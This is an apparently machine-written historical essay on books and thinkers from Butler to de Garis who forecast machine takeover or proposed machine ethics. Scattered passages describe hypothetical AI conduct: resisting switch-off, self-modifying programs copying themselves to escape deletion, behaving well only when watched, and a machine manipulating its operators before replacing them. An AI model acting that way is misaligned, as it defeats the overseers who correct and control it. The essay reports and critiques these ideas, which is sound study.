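# Early Books on Machine Ethics and Robot Takeover, and the Neglect of AI Safety in the 1990s

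## The question and what had been said before the 1990s

Between 1988 and 2009, a handful of authors wrote books asking whether intelligent machines would displace humanity, or whether engineers could give such machines a sense of right and wrong. In *March of the Machines* (1997), for example, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, forecast that machines would come to rule the Earth. In *Beyond AI* (2007), the American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued for building machines with a conscience. These questions drew wide interest only in the mid-2010s, around the time of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

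"Early" may be the wrong word, though. By 1997 the fear of machine rule was well over a century old, and some of the founders of computing had voiced it. Did such an old warning, from such eminent people, really lead to so little, and if so, why? The answer depends on which subject one means and what counts as neglect.

### Terms

A takeover means that machines, not humans, come to decide what happens on Earth. Machines could take over by force, but it could also happen without violence if people came to depend on them too heavily to switch them off, or if machines gradually replaced people in every job that carries authority.

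Many who expect a takeover also expect superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Some expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid chain of improvement. A takeover doesn't strictly require either, because people can become dependent on quite stupid machines.

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves act on moral principles, as distinct from the ethics of the people who use them. AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems from causing serious harm. The term "AI safety" came into general use only after 2009, so a search for it in writing from the 1990s will miss work that went by other names.

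A person can work on machine ethics without believing that machines will take over. Suppose a programmer is writing dispatch software for an ambulance service. One ambulance is free and two people need it. An old man ten minutes away has chest pain, and a child two minutes away has a broken arm and has already waited an hour. The programmer must decide how much weight the software gives to danger, distance and waiting time. That decision builds a moral judgement into a machine that will never do anything except send ambulances. Conversely, someone convinced that machines will take over may see no point in teaching them morals and may want to smash them instead, as was proposed in the earliest text on the subject.

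Neglect can mean too little public attention (newspaper stories, broadcasts, popular books), scholarly writing (papers that other researchers can cite and answer) or funded research (salaries, grants, institutes). Newspapers can cover a subject heavily for years while no university pays anyone to study it, and a few scholars can write about it in their spare time without the public noticing. The claim that people neglected AI safety in the 1990s could therefore be true of funding, partly true of scholarship and false of press coverage.

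### From Butler to Turing

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman working in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a letter to The Press titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. It applied the ideas in Charles Darwin's *The Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines. Butler argued that machines had improved far faster than animals or plants. Their usefulness to humans drove their development as natural selection drove that of living things, and engineers kept adding self-regulating parts that would one day serve machines as intellect serves people. He predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Humans would live in some comfort, because the machines would still need people to feed, repair and breed them.

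In Butler's account, machines take over without a revolt, as people come to depend on them. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine. If his readers found that impossible, he added, this proved that their servitude had begun.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this, and he did not hold the position for long. Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace his changes of mind in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. By 1865 he was describing machines as extensions of the human body that were good for the species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he described them as parasites that exploit the human taste for comfort, and he worried that the human body might waste away from disuse.

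Fiction writers then took up the idea. Taylor and Dorin, who searched mainly in English, found a long line of such stories. The most famous is *R.U.R.*, a play published in 1920 by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which gave English the word "robot". Its robots are biochemical workers made on a factory line, cheap and without feelings. To improve them, a scientist at the factory experiments with giving them pain and irritability. This leads them to despise their masters and take over by force. The besieged humans can bargain only with the secret formula that the robots need to make more of their kind.

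In the story "Runaround" (1942), the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics, which are built into the robots themselves. They require a robot to prevent harm to humans, to obey humans unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. Pedrochaves's *History of AI Risk Thought* dates the first concern with AI safety to this story. The laws are machine ethics in the strict sense, because they are principles for the machine itself to act on. But Asimov based his plots on the laws' failures. In "Runaround", a robot receives a casually worded order to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place, and it circles the spot at the distance where obedience and self-protection balance. Jack Williamson went further in *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes in a timeline of ideas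 about AI as a catastrophe. Williamson's machines, ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, do so by meddling in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

Alan Turing, who was building computers, took up the idea from novelists. He discussed it in two BBC radio talks in 1951, which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length. In one, he said that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. He thought the danger would almost certainly come within the next thousand years if it came at all. In the other, he reasoned that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would soon outstrip human powers, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", an idea he credited to *Erewhon*.

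Gonçalves argues that Turing was writing satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their position, and that he also believed such machines were possible and rather looked forward to them. If that reading is right, Turing belongs in the history of takeover forecasts but hardly in the history of AI safety, because he offered no safeguard beyond the power switch and did not seem to want one.

### Wiener, Samuel and Good

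Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, did want safeguards. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture he gave in December 1959 and *Science* printed the following May, he set out to refute the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

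Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would best have separated wins from losses, and plays on with those. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine could beat the person who had programmed it.

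He then argued that a machine that acts faster than its operators can follow may do damage before they know that anything is wrong. An off switch does not help people who lack the information to use it. He compared such operators to a patient with healthy muscles who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. His second argument was about the machine's purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that cannot be sold, and a machine trained on war games with badly drawn rules may win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

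Wiener's argument about purposes does not require a machine that hates anyone or is cleverer than its makers. Separately, he invoked Butler, warning that machine dominance came nearer as machines improved, and he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written the checkers program that Wiener had used against the view Samuel now defended. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* counts that program among the earliest successes of AI. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes a passage from the reply, in which Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary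 intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified.

That answers Butler better than it answers Wiener, whose bottle factory has no will either. The factory does exactly what its owner specified, and Wiener located the danger in the subsidiary intentions that follow from a careless instruction. Samuel was right that machines did not want anything, but his own program was some evidence that people cannot foresee everything their instructions imply. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears largely unjustified, though he granted that computers had advanced well beyond what Wiener had expected in 1952.

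Wiener developed the case in a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He observed that magic in folk tales grants wishes literally, and that automation would be just as literal. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son. People normally reach their goals by checking progress along the way and turning back if necessary. If the checking is built into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they lose the chance to turn back. Wiener also addressed the engineers' standard answer, the fail-safe device, which makes a machine break down harmlessly. He said it works only against a danger that someone has already recognised, and a remote threat of human extermination might go unrecognised until it was too late. He also suspected that some people liked automatic decisions because they could blame the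 machine.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that later takeover arguments relied on most, which he called an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and those could design better ones still. Good said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, according to his own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

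Good's argument is weakest in the step from "could design better machines" to an explosion. A machine may be able to improve on itself, but each improvement may be smaller or harder to make than the last, and the definition does not rule that out. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a later study of the idea, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that many people have questioned Good's confidence. Good spent much of his own paper on a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning.

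Good kept returning to the danger. In 1959 he had already written that such an explosion might bring utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he argued against relying on the power switch that Turing had mentioned, because a clever machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Muehlhauser reprints both passages, along with Good's 1970 request that somebody start an association to consider the matter and his hope that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

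As pedrochaves remarks, they had not. Muehlhauser's timeline has three entries between Good's appeal and 1988: a 1974 paper by Julius Lukasiewicz, a novel about a self-improving computer worm, and Good again, in 1982, wondering whether to build the machine first and then ask it to solve ethics. The timeline is explicitly incomplete and lists only new ideas, so the small number of entries does not prove that nobody else discussed the subject. Muehlhauser also thought that interest grew after 1993, which does not fit a simple account of neglect in the 1990s.

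The debate had also reached the public. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers covered Wiener's lecture, cast him as a better-educated Butler, and then ran Samuel's rebuttal as reassurance from IBM. In October 1964 *Fortune* magazine ran a feature, Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, on the old fear that human inventions might overwhelm their makers. By 1965 the subject had press coverage and a few serious papers in respectable places, but nothing like the association that Good would ask for five years later.

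### The AI winter and the machines of the mid-1990s

AI had already been through one "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and confidence in the field, before the one that shaped the 1990s. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi lists some of the promises that preceded the earlier winter. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early learning machine, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. A year later the ALPAC report, an official American review, led to funding cuts for machine translation.

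Simon's 20 years ended in 1985, during another boom. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply large sets of if-then rules engineers had written from interviews with specialists. The programs could do well within a narrow subject, but they failed badly at its edges and were expensive to update. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, and US military funding tightened at about the same time. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build reasoning computers, wound down in the early 1990s well short of its aims. Some researchers stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" for their own work.

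The work continued under other names and had visible results by the middle of the decade. In 1994 Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, took the man-machine world title in checkers, the game Samuel had worked on. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 per cent of a drive across the United States, while the researchers on board worked the pedals. IBM's Deep Blue lost a chess match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him in May 1997. That year shops also began to sell software that took dictation at ordinary speaking speed.

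In 1997, a reviewer who opened a book about machines taking over had just seen the computer Deep Blue defeat the best chess player alive. Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second with hardware built for chess. It could not have played checkers, and nothing in it carried over to any other task. No robot could reliably tidy a room, and no program could hold an ordinary conversation for long. The revival that American Scientist called an "AI spring" came 14 years later, when 160,000 people enrolled in a free online AI course from Stanford University.

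## What the books on machine takeover argued, 1988 to 2005

Warwick's *March of the Machines*, written for readers who knew nothing about AI, went on sale in Britain in March 1997, two months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Warwick expected machines to enslave people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines at least as capable as those Warwick described, but looked forward to them. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who was trying to build an artificial brain, thought people would kill each other by the billion over whether to build such machines.

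### Warwick's argument

Warwick had presented the idea in public 18 months before the book. Connor (1995) reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'* that Warwick told a meeting of the British Association, which ran Britain's yearly science festival, that a computer would match some human thinking abilities within 50 years and that machines could begin to take over by the end of the next century. He said it would be crazy to rule out this possibility. By March 1997 he was much surer. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article published the day after the book, he told readers to prepare for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets".

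Warwick started from the claim that humans rule the Earth because they are more intelligent than anything else on it. Many animals are stronger or faster. He then wrote that if someone came into the world with 1,000 times the normal brain power, people could put the newcomer in concrete boots, drop them in the Thames at night and sleep soundly. This example damages his case, because it implies that even an enormous lead in intelligence would not be enough by itself. Warwick seems to have noticed the gap, because in an interview with the writer Roy Christopher (Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*) he put human dominance down to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". His argument therefore also has to explain how machines would get that power.

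He thought it obvious that machines would be cleverer than people. He did not claim that they would think or be conscious in the same way, and he thought the differences favoured the machines. A network of machines, for example, can keep growing because it does not have to fit inside a skull. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) he listed abilities in which computers already surpassed people, including calculation, speed, memory and logic, and added that machines could sense ultrasound, infrared and X-rays. He asked in what ways the human brain was going to stay ahead.

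Warwick's evidence came from his own laboratory. The Seven Dwarfs were small wheeled robots that avoided obstacles, looked for a charging point when they ran low on power and got better with practice. In 1998 one of them learned to move around a pen in Reading and then trained another robot, in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. Warwick told Salon that the demonstration was fairly simple but critical, because it showed that robots learn and don't merely do what someone has programmed. It did show this, as Samuel's checkers program had nearly 40 years earlier, but neither gave anyone a way to tell how far learning could go. According to Andrew's (1999) review of the revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, Warwick admitted how large the gap was between his robots and a machine that could challenge humanity.

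The argument was that people would hand power to machines because they were competing with each other. A firm that automates a decision saves money and time, and its rivals have to follow. Warwick's military example was a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft without waiting for a human order. Suppose two hostile countries each have such a system but require a general to confirm every launch, which takes ten minutes. If one country drops the rule, it can launch ten minutes sooner, so the other drops it too, although both were safer with the generals in charge. Warwick added that an intelligent system might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had one too, and that war would become a chess game between machines with people as the pawns.

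This part of the case holds up best. It doesn't require the machines to be malicious or very intelligent, and each government acts sensibly from its own point of view. When Christopher asked Warwick whether he feared commercial and military work more than academic research, Warwick said the dangers lay in those areas, and hence in politics.

So far the argument has not assumed that machines want anything. Warwick allowed that they might begin with no intention of ruling anyone. But he argued that some would learn or rewrite their own programs, and any that drifted towards a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist being switched off. For example, if a bank runs 100 trading programs that keep altering themselves, and an engineer deletes the worst 50 every month, a program that happens to copy itself to another computer before the deletion will survive, along with its copies, even though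 nobody gave it a wish to live. Andrew reports that Warwick saw the greatest threat in roughly this kind of system, networks that trade directly on the stock market, because they pursue goals too fast for humans to check them. Warwick also worried about autonomous weapons such as cruise missiles, because their designers have good reason to build in some self-preservation.

Selection can also favor obedience. Farmers have made cattle docile over thousands of years by breeding from the calm ones, and an engineer who keeps the obedient programs does much the same. Warwick's premise therefore requires machines that either change faster than people can inspect them or behave well only when watched. Neither condition is absurd, but he needed to argue for one of them.

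The second chapter of Warwick's book described a worst case in which machines exploit people as people have exploited farm and draught animals, and a later chapter added hunting for sport and gladiatorial combat. In *The possibility of robot domination* (Whitby, 2000), the philosopher of AI Blay Whitby noted that Warwick attached predictions for 2050 to these scenarios. Warwick expected the worst because of how humans had behaved. He had told the British Association that people could hardly rely on robots to be nice to less intelligent creatures when people were not.

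The comparison with livestock is effective in debate but shaky. People keep cattle for meat, milk and labour, but a machine that is better than humans at everything has no obvious use for keeping humans. A will to survive would explain why such a machine might stop people switching it off, and perhaps why it might kill them, but not why it would farm them. Whitby complained in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000) that Warwick had supplied no motive for tyranny beyond intelligence itself.

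### The off switch, the treaty and the implant

Warwick expected readers to object that people can always switch a machine off. He answered in his article that a country that switched off its military computers would be exposed to an enemy that had left its own running. He added that the internet was too big to switch off and that people depended on it too much. *The latest in silicon implants* (Swain, 1998), a profile of Warwick, gives another of his examples, the computers that run the stock market.

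In these examples, the machines don't resist being switched off, but people depend on them too much to do it. This updates Butler's account of dependence. But dependence alone doesn't give machines control, just as London's dependence on its sewers doesn't put the sewers in charge of the city. For a takeover, the machines must also make important decisions too quickly or too obscurely for anyone to overrule them. Missile defence and automated trading fit that description, but the internet of 1997 did not, since it mostly carried messages between people. Warwick replied that people were giving the internet more intelligence all the time and would ultimately lose control of it.

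Warwick's publisher, Century, advertised his *March of the Machines* (1997) as a call for an urgent "anti-proliferation treaty", presumably modelled on the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The description of the revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, repeated the claim. A treaty would suit the arms race in Warwick's argument, because two governments that each fear falling behind can both gain by stopping together. Yet Warwick did not ask for a treaty in his own article about the book, Andrew did not mention one in his long review, and the University of Illinois Press left it out of its description of the American paperback, *March of the Machines* (2004). The proposal is best treated as the publisher's account of the book, and Warwick did not become known for it.

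Warwick became known for putting a chip in his arm. In August 1998 a surgeon implanted a 23-millimetre glass capsule that identified him to sensors around his building. For nine days doors opened for him, lights came on and his office greeted him by name. He next planned to connect a device to the nerves in his arm and give his wife an identical one so that they could exchange signals. He told Salon that machine intelligence had to be connected to the human brain somehow and that "it's a race against time". According to the *Times Higher Education*'s review of his next book on the subject, *Slaves of the machines* (2000), the only hope he offered was to turn people into cyborgs, part human and part machine.

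Warwick had already said in 1995 that people would be left behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power" on to their brains. His 1997 book may have been gloomier. In a mailing-list exchange titled *Re: Professor set to 'control' wife by cyborg implant*, one reader of the revised edition took him to reject both uploading and machine-enhanced humans. Molloy (2001) quoted him as asking why the machines should listen if people tried to bargain.

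An implant that opens doors is far from one that makes people more intelligent. Warwick himself also raised a problem with the plan. He felt close to the computer after a few days with the chip, and he told Salon that someone who linked their brain to a machine in this way would become something different, with different values and judgement. If so, the plan might preserve the cyborgs but lose whatever people wanted to save.

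### Warwick's dates

The blurb of the 1997 edition claimed that robots already had the brain power of insects, would have the brain power of cats within five years, and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to 50 years. J. Mark Bishop, who had worked with Warwick at Reading, recalled the same progression from insect to cat to human (Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*). Blurbs exaggerate, but Warwick also gave dates to journalists. In 1995 he predicted a machine with some human thinking abilities within 50 years. In 1999 he told Salon that computer brains with roughly human power, or more, were 20 to 30 years away.

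The forecast of a machine with the brain power of a cat fell due in 2002. "Brain power" is vague enough to leave room for excuses, since it could refer to the number of operations a computer performs. If it refers to what a cat can do, such as stalk a bird along a fence or find its way home across unfamiliar ground, the forecast failed. The Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that went on sale that year, got round a room largely by bumping into the furniture. Warwick had seen for himself how hard it was for robots to cope with the physical world. He once entered a waist-high robot in a half-marathon with 1,000 human runners, programmed to follow an infrared signal from a pack on his waist. Infrared from the sun confused the robot, and at the start it set off in the opposite direction and fell over a kerb.

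The range for human-level intelligence began in 2007, when no robot was close to it, but it ends in 2047, so the later date can't be called wrong yet. That date seems far more plausible in 2026 than it did in the early 2000s, because AI programs now outperform most people at much of mathematics, programming and written work. The range Warwick gave Salon, 2019 to 2029, was a better guess than the blurb's first date. He was mistaken about the route, though. He expected robots to progress from the intelligence of an insect to that of a cat and then a human, but software could discuss philosophy before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

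### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, nine years before Warwick's book. As the title suggests, he saw intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and thought it natural for them to inherit the world. Some of his short-range predictions proved accurate. In *Emptying the Trash*, a review of Moravec's next book, *Robot*, Walker (1999) pointed to personal computers more powerful than the mainframes of around 1980, software that recognised print and speech, and an experimental German robot that vacuumed floors.

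*Robot* made a forecast with specific dates, based on simple arithmetic. Moravec measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He estimated that it would take about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the human retina, whose wiring neuroscientists understood fairly well. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put the brain's requirement at 100 million MIPS. The computing power available to an individual AI or robotics program rose from 30 MIPS in 1994 to 500 MIPS in 1998, doubling about once a year.

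The remaining gap was a factor of 200,000 (100 million divided by 500), or about 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, closing it would take about 18 years, until 2016. At one every 18 months, it would take about 26 years, until the winter of 2024–25. Moravec predicted that home computers would get there before 2030, which allowed some margin. If doublings had slowed to one every two years, he would have missed by about three years.

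A forecast of this sort changes little even if its estimate of the brain's computing power is far off. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, about 200 times Moravec's figure. Because 200 is fewer than eight doublings, Kurzweil's figure delays the date on the same curve by about eight years at the faster rate and 11 at the slower. This is probably why writers who used such curves were so confident, since they could be wrong about the brain by a factor of 200 and still expect the machines within their readers' lifetimes.

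They were also cheerful about it. Moravec advised humans to "gracefully retire" once robots had caught up. Those who wanted to keep up could upload their minds to a computer. In one version that Walker describes, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans the brain a portion at a time and builds a full copy in a machine beside the operating table. At the end the surgeon disconnects the old body. Moravec thought that anyone who objected that this produced a mere copy was too attached to a particular body. He expected that by about 2100 some minds would be redesigning themselves at will, and ordinary humans would find it hard to compete. People might live on as "valued houseguests", simulated in the memories of these minds.

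Whether that counts as survival depends on a view about personal identity that Moravec mostly took for granted. It also depends on whether the future minds acting as hosts would choose to preserve everyone, and Moravec gave much weaker reasons for thinking they would want to than for thinking they could.

Kurzweil expected less of a handover. He forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's capacity by about 2019, that people would put more and more computing into their own bodies, and that by 2099 there would be no clear line between humans and machines. There would then be no takeover in the ordinary sense, because there would no longer be two sides, but only if people did merge with machines and did so at roughly the same pace.

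### Why computing power is not enough

These calculations give a date when a computer could perform as many operations a second as a brain, but not when anyone would know which operations to perform. If someone took a modern laptop back to 1955, programmers there would have a machine far faster than any they had, but it could not take dictation until they had worked out how to write the software.

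Moravec's own comparisons show the problem. He estimated that the supercomputers of the late 1990s ran at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the speed of a human brain and similar to a monkey's, yet none of them behaved remotely like a monkey. At one doubling a year, they would have matched the human brain's speed after five more doublings, in about 2004. A few years later, de Garis wrote in *The Artilect War*, a conference paper summarising his book on the subject, that the top supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but "far from being intelligent by human standards".

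When colleagues raised this objection, de Garis replied that nature builds an intelligent, conscious being out of molecules every time a baby develops, so science can do it too, by copying nature's method if all else fails. He expected molecule-sized robots to explore the brain's circuits and engineers to build what the robots found. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that machine intelligence is impossible, as Bishop and others do on philosophical grounds. But it doesn't help establish when machine intelligence will arrive, because the curve for chips can't be used to predict when neuroscientists will understand the brain.

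Yet the people who calculated with MIPS were partly right. Much of the later progress came from programs that learn their own procedures from examples, and those programs improve a great deal with more computing power. Fast hardware turned out to be necessary and made methods much easier to find, but people still had to invent them.

### De Garis and the artilect war

De Garis took up the subject before Warwick and in more academic venues. His *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?* (De Garis, 1989) introduced the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than humans. He predicted that within a generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them. He expected the main question in world politics would then be which species was to be dominant.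 He ended with a plea for a world conference on the question, much as Good had asked for an association in 1970.

That May he wrote a companion piece, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), which appeared in a philosophy journal. In it he compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where their work might lead. He considered artilects more dangerous than atomic bombs in one respect, because a bomb is totally stupid and so people control it.

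The article also explains why de Garis had no faith in built-in safeguards. He accepted that engineers would build machines that were fairly intelligent and completely obedient, but he worried about a machine clever enough to redesign itself. It would experiment on its own structure, keep the changes that worked and repeat the process, far faster than biological evolution. Any machine judges whether a change has worked by some top-level structures, and if it alters those, it has nothing above them by which to judge the alteration. Living things have the same problem, and for them the test is survival. De Garis suspected that artilects might have no other test.

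From this he concluded that nobody could rely on a moral code that engineers had installed at the start. The machine's "moral circuits" might change until it no longer felt any sympathy for people, and people would not be intelligent enough to predict this. He thought Asimov's Three Laws were the wrong tool for a machine that makes random changes to itself, and wrote that Asimov's robots were not artilects.

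De Garis's argument depends heavily on the changes being random. A machine that sincerely aimed to protect people would have a reason to refuse any change that would make it stop caring about them, just as a devoted parent would refuse a pill that removed all love for their children. It could judge the change by its current standards, without needing any higher ones. This is a serious gap in the argument, but the safeguards could still fail, because the machine would have to predict the effects of its own changes correctly, and because a machine whose first aims were slightly wrong would protect those just as carefully. De Garis's pessimism is most convincing for machines produced by trial and error, which was how he was trying to build artificial brains.

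If safeguards fail, the remaining option is not to build artilects. De Garis doubted that governments would manage this. In 1990 he thought they had 20 to 50 years to do it. A ban would need a world state to enforce it, and military planners would argue that the other side might get smarter robot soldiers first. He hoped the problem might push countries to form a minimal world government. He also suggested sending the people who wanted artilects to a distant planet to build them there, though that might not work because the artilects could come back.

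By then he had already named the two sides of the conflict he expected. Cosmists want to build artilects and regard it as humanity's duty to start the next stage of evolution. Their opponents, whom he first called Terras and later Terrans, want humans to remain dominant on Earth. De Garis (2001) turned this into a forecast in *The Artilect War*, a book-length draft. Household robots would improve with every model until their owners began to ask how intelligent the machines might become. Rivalry between the United States and China would sustain military funding. Cosmists would accept some risk of human extinction to create gods, and Terrans would decide that killing a few million Cosmists was justified to save billions of people.

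The book came out in 2005. His conference summary gives the sequence in more detail. Political parties form around the issue, followed by assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories. The Terrans know they would lose once the artilects exist, so they seize the world government before then and begin a purge. The Cosmists have been reading the Terrans' arguments and are ready. De Garis dated the war to the late 21st century and expected billions of deaths, for which he coined the word "gigadeath".

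He estimated the number of deaths by extrapolating from earlier wars. He put the Napoleonic wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, then extended the curve a century or so to reach billions. Three wars are very few data points for a curve, and he gave no reason why wars should grow steadily larger over time. His first-strike argument is more interesting than the total. If each side believes that delay favours the other, both have a reason to attack early, even if neither wants a war. The same reasoning applies to Warwick's missile race, but here the fighting is between people.

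His figures for the machines themselves were just as large. He took the brain to have 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, every connection signalling at up to 10 bits a second, which comes to 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second. A hand-held object that stored one bit on each atom and switched each atom a million billion times a second would reach, by his rounding, 10<sup>40</sup>. That is a trillion trillion times more, and an artilect the size of an asteroid would add another factor of a trillion. He expected quantum computers to do better still, reasoning that they do a vast number of calculations at once. This overstates what they can do, because reading a quantum computer yields only one result, and methods for getting a useful one exist only for certain problems. These figures are also counts of switching operations, so the objection to Moravec's arithmetic applies to them too.

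De Garis did a rough test of one of his premises. At the end of his lectures he asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually between 40 and 60 per cent did. He took the even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be, although his audiences were not a representative sample of humanity and a show of hands committed them to nothing.

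In the 2001 draft, de Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, proud to be the father of the artificial brain but horrified at the thought of being the father of gigadeath. He did not think he should stop work, because he expected human-level AI to be decades off and useful robots to come first, and he thought it was enough for the public to start the debate early. He admitted that he had lain awake looking for a realistic way to avoid the war and had not found one.

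### Where the four authors disagreed

They agreed that machines would surpass human intelligence, probably within a century. Their differences come after that point.

| Author | Is a takeover likely? | Would it be bad? | Can anything be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick | Yes, and close to certain by 1997 | Yes, it means slavery | Connect human brains to machines; a treaty, according to his publisher |
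| Moravec | Yes, by gradual replacement | No, the machines are humanity's heirs | Retire, or upload |
| Kurzweil | A merger is more likely | No | Join in |
| De Garis | Only if the Cosmists get their way, and a war over it is almost certain | Possibly fatal to humanity, but never to build artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy" | Debate it early; he found no way to avoid the war |

The disagreement over whether a takeover would be bad is more about values than machines, so no forecast of computing power could settle it. Moravec, and de Garis when he argued as a Cosmist, cared more about how much intelligence the universe would contain than about whether any of it was human. De Garis liked to tell a story about an alien that visits the Earth 3 billion years ago and prevents bacteria from ever evolving into anything larger. He argued that this would have been a tragedy, even though bacteria have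 fared badly since larger life evolved. Someone who cares about particular people will find little comfort in this argument.

Warwick and Kurzweil thought people could keep up with machines by becoming cyborgs, but de Garis called such hopes naive. He argued that this would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, which it obviously would not. He calculated that a piece of matter no bigger than a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the brain's computing capacity, so a mother who added one to her baby's brain would have a child that spent about a trillionth of its mind on human thoughts. Terrans would see that child as an artilect with a human face, harder to spot than the ordinary kind. His objection applies to complete fusion, and a modest implant might escape it but would not keep anybody level with an artilect.

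De Garis called for a world conference and a new branch of moral philosophy, which he later named artilect ethics, while Warwick urged people to wire themselves to machines. Neither man campaigned for research into how to give a machine a purpose and be sure it was the right one, a need Wiener had pointed to decades earlier with his bottle factory example. De Garis argued that such research would fail against a machine that rewrites itself. Warwick told Salon that people would be "crazy and stupid" to give machines power over how the world operates, but he continued to build robots that learn.

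## Books on giving machines ethics, and which book came first

A few writers in these years did take up Wiener's problem of how to give a machine the right purpose. Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, published *Artificial Morality* in 1992, five years before Warwick's book. Hall put an essay on the web in 2000 and later expanded it into *Beyond AI*. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, released a book-length text online. The Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2009. Hall and Wallach each claimed that his own book was the first of its kind, and both can be right only if they meant different things.

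### Danielson's virtuous robots

Danielson wanted to know whether it can be rational to be moral. He wrote small computer programs and had them play games that model social problems, whereas philosophers usually discuss the question with people in mind.

The most important of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and neither knows what the other will do. Under the usual scoring, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Cheating therefore earns more points whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

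Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, had shown in the early 1980s that cooperation can benefit players who meet many times. The program that won his tournaments, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. But someone who cooperates only to avoid later retaliation is being prudent, which is not the same as being moral. Danielson wanted programs that would cooperate even if they met only once.

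Danielson's solution was to let the programs inspect and run each other before they move, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. But if each program waits to see what the other will do, neither ever moves, so Danielson had to write approximate versions of his players that could at least cope with their own copies.

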